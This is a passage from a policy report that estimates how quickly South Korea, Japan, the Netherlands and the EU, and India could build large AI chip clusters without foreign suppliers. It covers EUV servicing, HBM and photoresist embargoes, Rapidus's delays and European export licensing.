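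EUV machines would last longer unless ASML disabled them remotely. Without Dutch engineers and parts, most of the fleet might stop within 6 to 12 months, although no source gives a figure. That may be long enough to process the 33,000 wafers for the larger target. If each wafer needs 14 EUV exposures, one machine exposing 2,700 wafers a day could finish them in about six months, and Samsung could take parts from its other machines. Memory production depends less on EUV, since Micron has made HBM without it. SK hynix, however, plans to buy about $8 billion of EUV equipment by the end of 2027 (Garg (2026), in *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply*).

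If the EUV machines failed, Samsung could fall back on its 8-nanometre process, which uses only DUV lithography and made large graphics chips for Nvidia in 2020. Adapting an AI design to it might take one to two years. Meeting the larger target with chips that have a quarter of the H100's speed and the same memory would take about 100,000 wafers and 20 million HBM stacks. China could not spare that much memory, but the Korean firms make that much in less than eight weeks.

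### What Korea could refuse others

An embargo on Korean HBM would remove about 80 percent of the world's supply, and production of new AI chips would fall by a similar amount once stocks ran out, which would not take long. A Korean brokerage estimated in September that Samsung and SK hynix held less than ten days' stock of memory chips, according to 卜. Buyers could not easily go elsewhere, because Samsung has already sold all its HBM for 2027 and expects shortages to continue in 2028 (권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*). Korea could also withhold ordinary DRAM, which every server needs. Samsung and SK hynix had 66.5 percent of that market in the third quarter, according to 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*.

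A Korean embargo on HBM would be a strong threat against a state trying to stay at the frontier, but a much weaker one against a state rebuilding a fixed amount of compute. Micron should have capacity for about 100,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to *美 마이크론, HBM 생산능력 2배 확대…삼성·SK 격차 줄인다* (권, 2026). That capacity could equip a million H100s in about six weeks, so an embargo alone would not stop an American rebuild as long as Micron's Asian plants kept working. China has already lost legal access to most Korean HBM and is building its own supply.

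An embargo would also expose South Korea to retaliation. The United States could cut off chipmaking tools and software, and South Korea relies on the roughly 28,500 US troops stationed there to help deter the North. China could seize the large memory fabs that Samsung and SK Hynix run on its territory. South Korea's threat of an embargo is therefore most credible when other suppliers join it, or when the rebuilding state has already broken with Washington.

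### What South Korea could rebuild

**With no foreign help**, South Korea could reach the smaller target and probably the larger one, at least for running models. No other middle power owns domestic production of processors, HBM and packaging, so Korea is the closest of them to making a complete AI chip. But its production depends on foreign machines and chemicals lasting through the run.

The United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan are likely to cooperate as suppliers if Washington accepts the rebuild, but few of them are likely to if it does not. With their help, Korea could trade memory for unlocked Nvidia chips and exceed the larger target as fast as it could build data centres.

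**In years**, for a break at the end of 2026 with no old unlocked chips left, the estimates are as follows.

| | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Washington and the other suppliers cooperate | 0.5–1.5 | 2–4 |
| No foreign help | 1–2 | 2.5–5 |

No source gives these ranges. In the first row, chips would arrive within about seven months. The rest of the time is for construction, and the pace at Ulsan suggests that could be slow. The second row adds at least four months to package the chips for the smaller target, and one to two years to expand the packaging line for the larger one. Its upper end assumes that the EUV machines fail early and Samsung has to move the design to 8 nanometres. Training a frontier model on Korean chips could take a year or two longer in either column of that row.

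## Japan

Japan supplies the photoresist that South Korea's fabs would probably run short of first, but no plant in the country yet makes advanced processors in volume. Its chip companies had about half of the world market in the 1980s and have less than a tenth today, according to 半导体行业观察's *日本斥资1000亿，豪赌2nm* (2026), a Chinese version of a Reuters analysis. They stayed strong in materials and machines but stopped developing new logic processes at around 40 nanometres, about 15 years ago. The government is now paying Rapidus to go directly to 2 nanometres.

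### Public money for Rapidus

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in 2022, and the state soon became its main backer. Arab News' *Japan approves additional $4 bln for chipmaker Rapidus* (2026) reports that the industry ministry, METI, had approved 2.354 trillion yen ($15 billion) for research and development by April 2026. Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026) reports that the government has also bought 250 billion yen of shares and plans about 300 billion yen of subsidies for fiscal 2027, which begins in April 2027. Together these come to about 2.9 trillion yen.

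Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025) puts the total investment in the company's business plan at 7 trillion yen, or about $45 billion, as much as a complete cluster of a million H100s would cost. Rapidus hopes to raise around 1 trillion yen of this from private shareholders, but 32 companies contributed only 167.6 billion yen in the funding round that closed in February. The state will probably have to pay more than it has promised. Jiji Press' *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus* (2026) reported in August that METI would request money to buy more shares.

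### From IBM's process to a working chip

Rapidus licensed its chipmaking process from IBM. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the two companies became partners in December 2022 and that Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to Albany, New York, to learn the process. The process makes gate-all-around transistors, in which the electrode that switches the current surrounds the silicon channel on every side, which reduces leakage. IBM sold its chip factories in 2015, so it could teach Rapidus a laboratory process but not how to run it in volume.

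The Rapidus fab in Chitose, Hokkaido, received its first EUV machine in December 2024 and produced working 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025. Rapidus's chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, did not disclose how many chips worked, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025).

The next step was SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, which usually takes six transistors to store one bit. In November 2026, 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026) reported, citing insiders, that Rapidus still could not make usable SRAM. They said it had needed stable production by the summer and was at least months behind. A working transistor is weak evidence that a process can make processors, because almost all of a processor's SRAM cells must work too. An H100's largest cache alone has about 400 million cells. If one in a million failed, the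 cache would have 400 bad cells, and designers can include only a limited number of spares.

On 3 December Rapidus confirmed that production of some of its chips would slip to fiscal 2028 or later, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, explains that these are the chips for AI data centres. Rapidus still plans to start making simpler chips for cars and robots between October 2027 and March 2028, probably in limited volumes. The company says customers' growing demands have delayed its high-performance design kit, which contains the rules and files engineers need to lay out a chip for a particular process. It now expects to release the kit around 2028. Designers usually need at least another year after that, so AI chips from the company's Chitose plant look more likely in 2029 or 2030.

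Official statements gave little warning of this. METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026) described development as on schedule in April, and Koike told Reuters the same in October.

### What the planned output would be worth

Rapidus plans to start at 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 within a year. It first has to install and calibrate more than 200 machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up*. The table shows how long each target would take if Rapidus used all its wafers for AI chips and two 400-square-millimetre dies matched one H100. The two-die assumption is cautious because the H100's 80 billion transistors would fit on one such die at the density Wccftech reports for the process, 237 million transistors per square millimetre.

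| Share of dies that work | 100,000 H100-equivalents at 6,000 wafers a month | 1 million at 6,000 a month | 1 million at 25,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 weeks | 23 months | 6 months |
| 35% | 3 weeks | 7 months | 7 weeks |
| 60% | 12 days | 4 months | 4 weeks |

Samsung's reported yield on 2-nanometre phone chips implies a yield of about 18 percent for dies of this size, so 35 percent would be an excellent start for a newcomer. But even 10 percent would meet the smaller target, so the start date matters much more than the planned volume.

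### Doubts about customers

By April, Rapidus was talking to more than 60 companies and had given about 10 of them rough price quotes. None had publicly committed to a large order by early December. In October, Rapidus announced 17 partners, including the American software company Synopsys, but they will help customers design chips rather than buy wafers. One potential customer told Reuters that if it left TSMC and Rapidus then failed, it could not return to TSMC.

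Optimists point to the shortage of advanced chips. METI's *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要* projects that the supply of 2-nanometre chips will fall 10 to 30 percent short of demand in fiscal 2030. Akira Minamikawa of the research firm Omdia argues that many smaller customers cannot get capacity at TSMC. Kazuyoshi Saito, a securities analyst, is more worried about running a fab day and night at a steady yield, which even Samsung finds difficult.

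In a rebuild the government would be the customer, so the lack of orders would matter less. But engineers improve yield by processing many wafers and tracing the faults, so yield improves slowly at a fab with few orders. Rapidus hopes to compensate by processing wafers one at a time instead of in batches, which would give it data on each wafer and shorten turnaround. This method would suit a small, urgent government order, although nobody has run a high-volume fab entirely this way.

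### Kumamoto, Hiroshima and Japanese chip designs

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu, has made 12- to 28-nanometre chips since December 2024. TSMC began building a second fab there in 2025 and has upgraded its planned process to 3 nanometres, with production due around 2028. If that fab opens on time, it may make advanced processors in volume before Rapidus does.

The older fab could be useful sooner. Preferred Networks, an AI company in Tokyo, designed a training chip called MN-Core for TSMC's 12-nanometre process. It has four large dies, stores much of its working data on them, and has about half the H100's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At a yield of 60 percent, matching 100,000 H100s would take about 18,000 wafers. If the fab used 10,000 of its planned 55,000 wafers a month for MN-Core, this would take two months, and the larger target would take a year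 and a half. The rated speed overstates the chip's practical performance, because it has far less memory bandwidth than an H100 and few developers have written software for it.

Newer Japanese designs are further from production. gmt8press' *The Japanese government will provide additional support of over 600 billion yen* (2026) reports up to 76 billion yen of aid for Fujitsu and IBM Japan to develop energy-efficient AI chips, which Rapidus would probably make.

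Micron's plant in Hiroshima could make the HBM dies for either target within months, as it could for the United States. But Micron does much of its stacking in Taiwan, so Japan would have to add that step. Japan has a good base for this because Disco, a Japanese company, leads the market for the machines that thin and cut the dies.

Rapidus wants to join processors and HBM at Chitose, according to Li's *Rapidus links 2nm chips, HBM and advanced packaging in AI foundry strategy* (2026). TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (2026) says the company's prototype packaging line was in full operation by April, but volume production is not due until fiscal 2028.

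### Which plants Tokyo could direct

The government has more control over Rapidus than over any other advanced fab in Japan. It is the largest shareholder, and a golden share lets it veto share transfers and technology partnerships. Most of the government's shares carry no votes, but they convert into a controlling stake of about 60 percent if the company performs badly. A state agency also owns the buildings and equipment.

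TSMC owns about 86 percent of the Kumamoto venture, and Micron owns all of the Hiroshima plant. Both accepted Japanese subsidies that require them to keep producing for at least ten years, but not to make chips for the state. Japan has no close equivalent of the US Defense Production Act, so the government would probably need a new law to take over either plant. Even then, it would depend on recipes, software and senior engineers from Taiwan or the United States.

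### Power, money, people and existing chips

Japan's electricity demand peaks at around 165 gigawatts, so even the larger target would use less than 1 percent of supply. Location is a bigger problem, because eastern and western Japan run at different frequencies and can exchange only about 2 gigawatts, and data centres near Tokyo can wait years for a grid connection. SoftBank is converting part of a former display factory near Osaka into a data centre of about 150 megawatts, just enough for the smaller target. Like Taiwan, Japan imports most of its fuel and has only a few weeks' supply of natural gas.

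Japan could easily pay for a cluster. Its GDP is about $4.3 trillion, and if it invested in AI at the American rate, it could fund the smaller target in one month and the larger in nine.

Engineers are harder to find. Rapidus had just over 1,000 employees in December 2025, and the engineers who worked on Japan's last new logic processes are now at least middle-aged. Rapidus, TSMC and Micron all recruit from a working-age population that has shrunk from 87 million in 1995 to about 74 million. An industry association estimated in 2023 that the main chip companies would need 40,000 more workers within ten years.

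There is no reliable count of the AI chips in Japan. SoftBank has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, and the national research institute AIST has about 6,000 H200s. Together these equal roughly 20,000 H100s, a fifth of the smaller target. Foreign cloud companies have more. Europe 2031 also mentions Japanese data centres of several hundred megawatts that are still being planned. The national total is probably above the smaller target and well below the larger one.

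### What Japan could withhold

Japanese companies make about 90 percent of the world's photoresist and more than half of its 300-millimetre wafers. Tokyo Electron makes around 90 percent of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop the pattern after exposure, including nearly all those used with EUV lithography machines. The Japanese government can stop these exports by refusing licences. It also has direct influence over JSR, a large photoresist maker, which a state-backed fund bought in 2024.

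Photoresist gives Japan the most power over a rebuilding state, because stocks expire within months. Coating machines give it less, because those already in a fab keep working until they need parts. Wafers give it the least, because they keep for years and companies in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea also make them.

But the quantities are small. If each coat takes 2 millilitres, China would need 8,000 litres, or about 2,100 one-gallon bottles, to coat 40 immersion layers on each of the 100,000 wafers for the larger target. A smuggler could move that much in a few shipping containers, but would have to keep it cool and deliver it in fresh batches.

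### The 2019 restrictions on South Korea

Japan used this power in July 2019, when it began to require a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon; certain photoresists, mainly those for EUV; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for displays. Officials could take up to 90 days to decide on each application. Tokyo cited weaknesses in South Korea's export controls. The South Korean government called the restrictions retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers.

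Korean companies quickly replaced much of the hydrogen fluoride they had imported from Japan. Soulbrain expanded its production of the high-purity liquid within six months, and SK Materials began mass-producing the gas in June 2020. Korean imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell by 86 percent, from $67 million in 2018 to $9 million in 2020.

Korea took much longer to produce its own EUV photoresist. Dongjin Semichem's version reached Samsung's production lines only in late 2022, more than three years after the restrictions began, and Japan still supplied about four fifths of Korea's photoresist imports in 2021. Meanwhile, Samsung kept producing because Japan approved a first shipment after about five weeks and a Belgian plant partly owned by JSR supplied more. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023.

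The dispute involved slow licensing rather than an embargo, so it does not show how long a fab could keep running with no Japanese photoresist. It suggests how long a skilled chemical industry takes to develop a substitute when Samsung can test its samples. An embargo would do little against a rebuild that finished before its stock expired, or one that could wait three years or more for domestic photoresist. It would do most harm to a project that needed photoresist after its stock expired but could not wait that long, such as a Chinese attempt at the larger target.

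The restrictions also hurt Japan. Its hydrogen fluoride makers lost Korean sales they have not recovered, and the Korean government began subsidising substitutes for many other Japanese materials. Threatening to restrict exports again would give every other customer a reason to seek substitutes too.

### What Japan could rebuild

Japan could probably reach the smaller target with no foreign help, but the larger one is doubtful. Japan would have to either run TSMC's older Kumamoto fab without TSMC or get Rapidus's process working without IBM and the foreign toolmakers.

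The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are likely to cooperate if Washington accepts the rebuild. With their help, Japan could buy unlocked chips and pass the larger target as fast as it could build data centres. Japan's materials would give these suppliers a further reason to keep trading with it.

**In years**, for a break at the end of 2026 with no old unlocked chips left, the estimates are as follows.

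| | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Washington and the other suppliers cooperate | 0.5–1.5 | 2–4 |
| No foreign help | 1.5–4 | 3–7 |

No source gives these ranges. If the suppliers cooperate, chips would arrive after about seven months, and grid connections and construction would take most of the remaining time. The low estimates for rebuilding without foreign help assume that Japanese staff keep the Kumamoto fab running and adapt MN-Core within about a year. The high estimates assume that this fails and Japan must wait for Rapidus, whose AI chips would be delayed past 2030 if foreign suppliers stopped delivering its machines.

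By the early 2030s, Japan could have 2-nanometre production at Chitose, 3-nanometre production at Kumamoto and more HBM capacity at Hiroshima. If all three projects succeed, Japan might need only one to three years to reach either target on its own, but foreign companies would still own two of the three plants.

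## The Netherlands and the European Union

Every advanced fab in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan prints its finest patterns with EUV machines from ASML, in the Dutch town of Veldhoven. The Netherlands makes no frontier chips, but its government decides where these machines may go, so it can limit what other states rebuild. The European Union (EU) has fabs, chip designers, research lines and plenty of money, but nobody in the bloc makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

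### What ASML needs from others

Fabs worldwide use 314 EUV machines, and owners have decommissioned another 26, according to an ASML document described in TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026). Europe 2031 projects about 700 by 2031. It also projects that yearly growth in the world's AI computing power will slow from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold by then, mainly because of a shortage of EUV machines.

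ASML cannot expand quickly on its own because it buys parts from about 5,100 suppliers, by Low and colleagues' count. Inside an EUV machine, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turns them into a plasma that emits light, which mirrors guide to the wafer. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply the optics and the lasers, respectively, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) write in *ASML’s Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that if a Zeiss mirror were as large as Germany, its surface would deviate by at most a tenth of a millimetre. They argue that the hardest task is making all the parts work together despite one another's heat and vibration, which is also why copying a machine is so slow.

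The light source in ASML's EUV machines comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025), testimony to a congressional subcommittee, adds that ASML's advanced machines contain other parts that only American firms make. So although the Dutch government can stop the supply of new EUV machines by itself, it needs Germany and the United States to keep it going. The American share may grow. Silicon Canals reports that the US Commerce Department is taking $150 million of equity in xLight, a company developing a new light source for ASML's machines.

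### Who licenses exports

The Dutch government issues ASML's export licences. EU law provides a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses, but each member state, rather than the European Commission (the EU's executive), decides on its own companies' applications. A member state can also add goods to its national list for reasons of public security, as the Netherlands did with immersion DUV machines in 2023.

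American pressure has shaped these decisions since 2019, when the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block exports of EUV machines to China. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands informally agreed to restrict some older machines too. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) points out that Dutch controls did not cover the full range of advanced immersion machines until September 2024. Chinese buyers stocked up in the meantime and bought 70 percent of the immersion machines ASML sold that year.

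Washington has had less success with servicing. In April 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that American officials wanted the Dutch to stop companies from servicing machines already in China. Bits&Chips later reported that the Netherlands would let some service and spare-parts licences expire. But when McGuire testified in November 2025, allied toolmakers still had staff on site at SMIC's and Huawei's fabs.

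The MATCH Act would replace persuasion with a 150-day deadline for allies to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. After that, the Commerce Department would itself have to apply American controls to their equipment under the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology. The rule applies to ASML's machines because they use Cymer's light sources.

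In November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, criticised a US bill to curb ASML's sales, telling parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The bill's supporters hope to attach it to the annual US defence bill in December. If the ASML bill passes, the Dutch government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). The two governments still cooperate, however. In June the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*).

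ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* compares the dispute with one in 1982, when President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk expects less resistance this time, partly because the Netherlands and Japan have already tacitly accepted the American rule as a way to stop smuggling through other countries.

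The Netherlands would therefore probably refuse, willingly or not, to supply machines to a rebuilding state at odds with the United States. Refusing to supply the United States would be riskier, because the US government could stop Cymer's shipments in return.

### How long a machine runs without ASML

Refusing to service machines would affect a rebuild sooner than refusing to sell new ones. Gilli and colleagues report that ASML has about 10,000 support engineers inside its customers' fabs. They work twelve-hour shifts day and night, and each trains for close to a year before working on a machine alone. One engineer noticed by touch a slight warp in a cooling hose that would have stopped the machine at once if it had burst.

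Nobody has published a test of how long an EUV machine lasts without this support. Bloomberg's sources, quoted in the Bangkok Post, said only that the machines "quickly stop working" without ASML's spare parts. They also said that customers such as TSMC do some routine maintenance themselves, so these customers would already have some experience.

Tin gradually dirties the collector, the mirror that gathers light from the tin plasma. Chen reports in *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE* that the collector lost 10 percent of its performance after 200 billion pulses, or about 46 days of continuous firing. If it keeps losing light at that rate, the share left after *t* days is 0.9^(*t*/46), which falls to half after about ten months. Without a replacement collector, one machine would need about seven months to do the six months of exposures estimated for South Korea's larger target, if its speed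 fell in proportion to the light.

So the collector alone would not stop a rebuild, but a failed laser, pump or tin supply could. Even with full support, machines are available only 75 to 95 percent of the time, according to Chen's figures. A state could delay the problem by seizing local stocks of parts. ASML keeps parts close to its customers and meets more than 99 percent of requests within 24 hours. TRUMPF, the laser supplier, stores parts on site and trains ASML's staff to do over 95 percent of the service work on its equipment.

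The evidence is mixed on whether DUV machines could keep running without foreign servicing. Fedasiuk and Torres say the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ChinaTalk cites experts who think China's most advanced tools would all stop within a year without foreign servicing. But most field engineers in China are local people whom the fabs could hire, and unauthorised suppliers already sell parts. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* describes independent engineers improving machines with parts from secondary channels. EUV owners would have fewer such options because so few EUV machines exist.

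This is consistent with the estimate of 6 to 12 months for South Korea's EUV fleet, but the number of machines matters as much as their average life. If half the remaining machines failed every six months, a country with 10 would be down to three after ten months, while a country with 100 would take two and a half years to get there. Engineers could extend both periods by stripping failed machines for parts. Taiwan and South Korea could therefore finish a modest rebuild without ASML, while a newcomer with a few machines might not.

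These estimates assume that ASML does not switch the machines off remotely. Owners could disconnect them from the network, and ASML says it would detect the loss of contact. It has not said whether a disconnected machine would keep printing.

### Fabs and research lines in Europe

Europe makes advanced processors in volume at only one site, Intel's plant in Leixlip, Ireland.

| Plant | Process | Output |
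|---|---|---|
| Intel, Leixlip | Intel 4 and Intel 3, both with EUV | In volume since 2023; Intel publishes no figure |
| ESMC, Dresden | 28/22 and 16/12 nm | Due to start in late 2027; 40,000 wafers a month planned |
| GlobalFoundries, Dresden | 22 nm and older | Over 1 million wafers a year planned by the end of 2028 |
| imec, Leuven | 2 nm and below | Research quantities |

Intel 3 is roughly comparable to the process used to make the H100. Intel uses it for large server processors, so the company can evidently produce big dies at a useful yield. If Intel could spare 10,000 wafers a month at Leixlip, the plant could make the processors for the larger target in under three months, as Phoenix could. A designer would first have to spend a year or two adapting an AI chip to Intel's process.

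TSMC owns 70 percent of ESMC, and the European chipmakers Bosch, Infineon and NXP share the rest. ESMC's Dresden fab is meant to make chips for cars and industry, but its 12-nanometre process could make a chip like Japan's MN-Core. The 18,000 wafers estimated for the smaller target are less than two weeks of the plant's planned output. If the break came before the fab was ready, American and Japanese toolmakers might never finish equipping it.

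imec is a Belgian research centre that develops processes with the world's chipmakers. A photograph in Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, shows an EUV machine that engineers were assembling there in March 2026. To make the processors for the smaller target in a year, a line would have to finish 50 wafers a week at a yield of 60 percent. That sounds feasible, but research lines try out individual steps and rarely run one complete process every week. imec's more useful contribution would be engineers who could help a production fab.

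### No memory and little packaging

Germany's Qimonda was Europe's last large maker of DRAM, and it went bankrupt in 2009. A new producer would take a long time to catch up. China's CXMT, founded in 2016, needed about ten years and heavy state support to begin supplying HBM in quantity. Europe could salvage ordinary memory modules from idle servers, but these modules are far slower than HBM.

Advanced packaging is also scarce in Europe. In 2025 Intel cancelled a planned assembly plant in Poland, along with its fab in Magdeburg, Germany. Europe still has a better starting point in packaging than in memory, because the Dutch company Besi makes some of the best machines for bonding dies and German research institutes run pilot lines.

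European companies design AI chips but have no European factory to make them. France's VSORA designed its Jotunn8 chip for TSMC's 5-nanometre process. The chip's rated 8-bit speed is about 1.6 times the H100's, and it needs 288 gigabytes of HBM. The Dutch company Axelera designs smaller chips that don't use HBM, but they are only for running models, not training them. The French company SiPearl designs a general-purpose supercomputer processor, and TSMC makes it. The EU has people who could use a large cluster, since Mistral in Paris trains large language models from scratch.

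### Europe's share of AI computing

Europe has roughly 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Europe 2031. The paper forecasts that this share will rise to 8 percent in 2028, then fall to just above 5 percent in 2031 because other regions will build faster. It expects Europe's capacity to grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, with 37 percent of it in France. Europe 2031 estimates that a much more ambitious policy could raise Europe's share to 15 percent.

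These figures include Norway and Britain, which are outside the EU, and they assume that developers will complete most announced projects. Five percent of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents is about 850,000, so the EU probably has several times the smaller target but less than the larger one. European companies can import chips legally. The chips already in the EU would be the quickest source for a rebuild if they stayed unlocked, though American cloud companies own many of them.

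The EU also opened bidding in July 2026 for up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. The €10 billion in public money includes matching funds from member states, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*, although Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) describes it all as EU money. The EU hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. Only about €1 billion was firmly committed when bidding opened (Stan 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*), and the chips will be American.

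The full €30 billion, about $34 billion, would buy about 760,000 H100s with their buildings and power equipment, or a little over 100,000 per site. The committed €1 billion would buy about 25,000. Each finished gigafactory could therefore reach the smaller target, but if its chips came with locks, a break would switch them off too.

The EU has a GDP of about $20 trillion and, at the American rate of AI investment, could pay for the larger target in two months. Grid connections would take longer. More than 10,000 Dutch businesses are waiting for a new or larger connection, and Ireland, where data centres use over a fifth of the electricity, has restricted new ones around Dublin for years. France has more spare electricity. It exported 89 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of about 10 gigawatts, and the larger target needs 1.4 gigawatts. Europe 2031 also suggests reusing old industrial sites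 in Germany and Poland that still have gigawatt-scale connections.

### What 27 governments could do together

No single member state has everything Europe could contribute to a rebuild. The Netherlands has ASML, Germany has the optics and the Dresden fabs, Ireland has Intel's plant, Belgium has imec, and France has spare electricity and AI developers. Together they could design a processor, manufacture it and power a cluster. They would still lack high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which no member state makes.

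Member states would also have to agree. EU foreign policy decisions normally need unanimity, so one government could stop the bloc from jointly rejecting distributed control. Trade countermeasures are easier because they need only a qualified majority of 15 member states with 65 percent of the population. The same majority can declare a chip supply crisis under the EU's Chips Act of 2023, allowing the Commission to prioritise certain orders at some subsidised fabs. The act is meant for shortages in critical sectors, so using it to equip an AI cluster would invite a legal challenge.

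The five countries could bypass the other 22 with a joint project, as France, Germany and others did with Airbus. Ireland would be the least willing partner. Foreign multinationals, mostly American, pay over four fifths of its corporation tax, so seizing Intel's plant could cost Ireland far more than a cluster is worth.

In 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Guangdong, European carmakers ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch suspended the order after seven weeks. A government that took over Intel's Leixlip plant could also lose access to packaging, because Intel packages its processors elsewhere.

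Acting together would help the EU more as a buyer than as a manufacturer. SK hynix and Samsung need EUV machines and service, and Europe needs their memory. The Netherlands could propose trading one for the other on its own, but the offer would be more credible if Germany agreed to keep supplying optics and the EU's market were behind it. The United States could still obstruct the trade through Cymer.

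### What the Netherlands and the EU could rebuild

**With no foreign help**, the Netherlands could not reach either target within a decade, because it has no fab for advanced processors. The EU could perhaps reach the smaller target with processors that don't use HBM, but it is unlikely to reach the larger one.

If Washington accepts the rebuild, the suppliers likely to cooperate are the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. With their help, the EU could buy unlocked chips and exceed the larger target. The Netherlands could too, but its crowded power grid would slow it down.

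**In years**, for a break at the end of 2026 with no old unlocked chips left, the estimates are as follows.

| | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, suppliers cooperate | 0.5–2 | 3–6 |
| Netherlands, no foreign help | more than 10 | more than 10 |
| EU, suppliers cooperate | 0.5–1 | 1–3 |
| EU, no foreign help | 2–5 | 4–10 |

No source gives these ranges. Where suppliers cooperate, chips would arrive after about seven months. The EU could put the first 100,000 in data centres whose governed chips had stopped, but for a million it might have to wait for a planned gigawatt site. The low estimates for an EU without foreign help assume that Leixlip keeps running without Intel's support and that designers adapt a chip with on-board memory to the plant's process within two years. A cluster of these chips would be much better at running models than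 at training them. The high estimate for the larger target assumes that Europe has to develop HBM from scratch at about CXMT's pace.

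## India and Russia, which lack advanced chip factories

Unlike Europe, which has one plant that can print advanced processors in volume, India and Russia have none. They don't make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) either, so a rebuild in either country would depend on foreign chips. The main difference between them is that India imports American AI chips legally, while Russia has been under an American chip embargo since 2022.

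### India's first large fab

Tata Electronics is building the fab in Dholera, Gujarat, with processes from the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC. According to the Indian prime minister's website, PMIndia, the fab has a planned capacity of 50,000 wafers a month and a cost of 910 billion rupees, or about $11 billion when the cabinet approved it in 2024.

Tata's Indian fab will start mainly at 90 nanometres, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in TrendForce's *Tata's India Fab Reportedly to Launch at 90nm Instead of 28nm* (2026). Tata's holding company had named 28 nanometres in its annual report a year earlier, but Tata Electronics says it always meant to begin with 55 and 90 nanometres and add 28 later. Under its partnership with Tata, PSMC can offer nothing finer than 28 nanometres.

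The opening date has also slipped. At the ground-breaking in March 2024, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised the first chip for December 2026, according to The Pioneer's *First chip from Tata's Dholera plant will be out in December 2026* (2024). By July 2026, 28 months later, he expected commercial operations in mid-2028, so the wait had shortened only from 33 months to about 23. In September he still expected the first wafer in 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026).

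ASML agreed in May 2026 to provide technology for the fab. If a break came before the machines were installed and working, India could be left with an expensive fab that can't make chips.

The government's plans for smaller nodes contradict each other. Vaishnaw wants India to be able to make 3-nanometre chips by 2032 and 2-nanometre chips by 2035, according to Outlook Business' *India Targets 2nm Chip Manufacturing by 2035 Under Semicon 2.0*. But *Future of India's Semiconductor Industry* (2026), from the government's own policy think tank, NITI Aayog, advises against trying to catch up in the foundry race. It recommends several fabs for older chips and, six to ten years from now, a single one at 14 to 7 nanometres for strategic needs.

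NITI Aayog's timetable is easier to believe. The think tank estimates that a fab takes four to five years to begin production, so a 3-nanometre plant would need a site, money and a technology partner by about 2028 to start production in 2032. Only a few companies have a 3-nanometre process, and Vaishnaw named none of them as a partner.

### A subsidy for large fabs, and plants for simple packaging

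In July 2026 India's cabinet approved Semicon 2.0, a subsidy programme of 1.275 trillion rupees, or about $14 billion. The India Semiconductor Mission, the agency that runs it, will pay 40 percent of the eligible capital cost of a silicon fab. The fab must use 300-millimetre wafers and have a capacity of at least 40,000 a month. The applicant must own or license a production-ready process, but it does not have to be an advanced node.

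These terms suit a country that wants to replace imported chips for cars and appliances, but they are poorly suited to rebuilding frontier AI compute. They would exclude a pilot line making 1,000 advanced wafers a month, which would be far more useful for a rebuild than 40,000 wafers at 90 nanometres.

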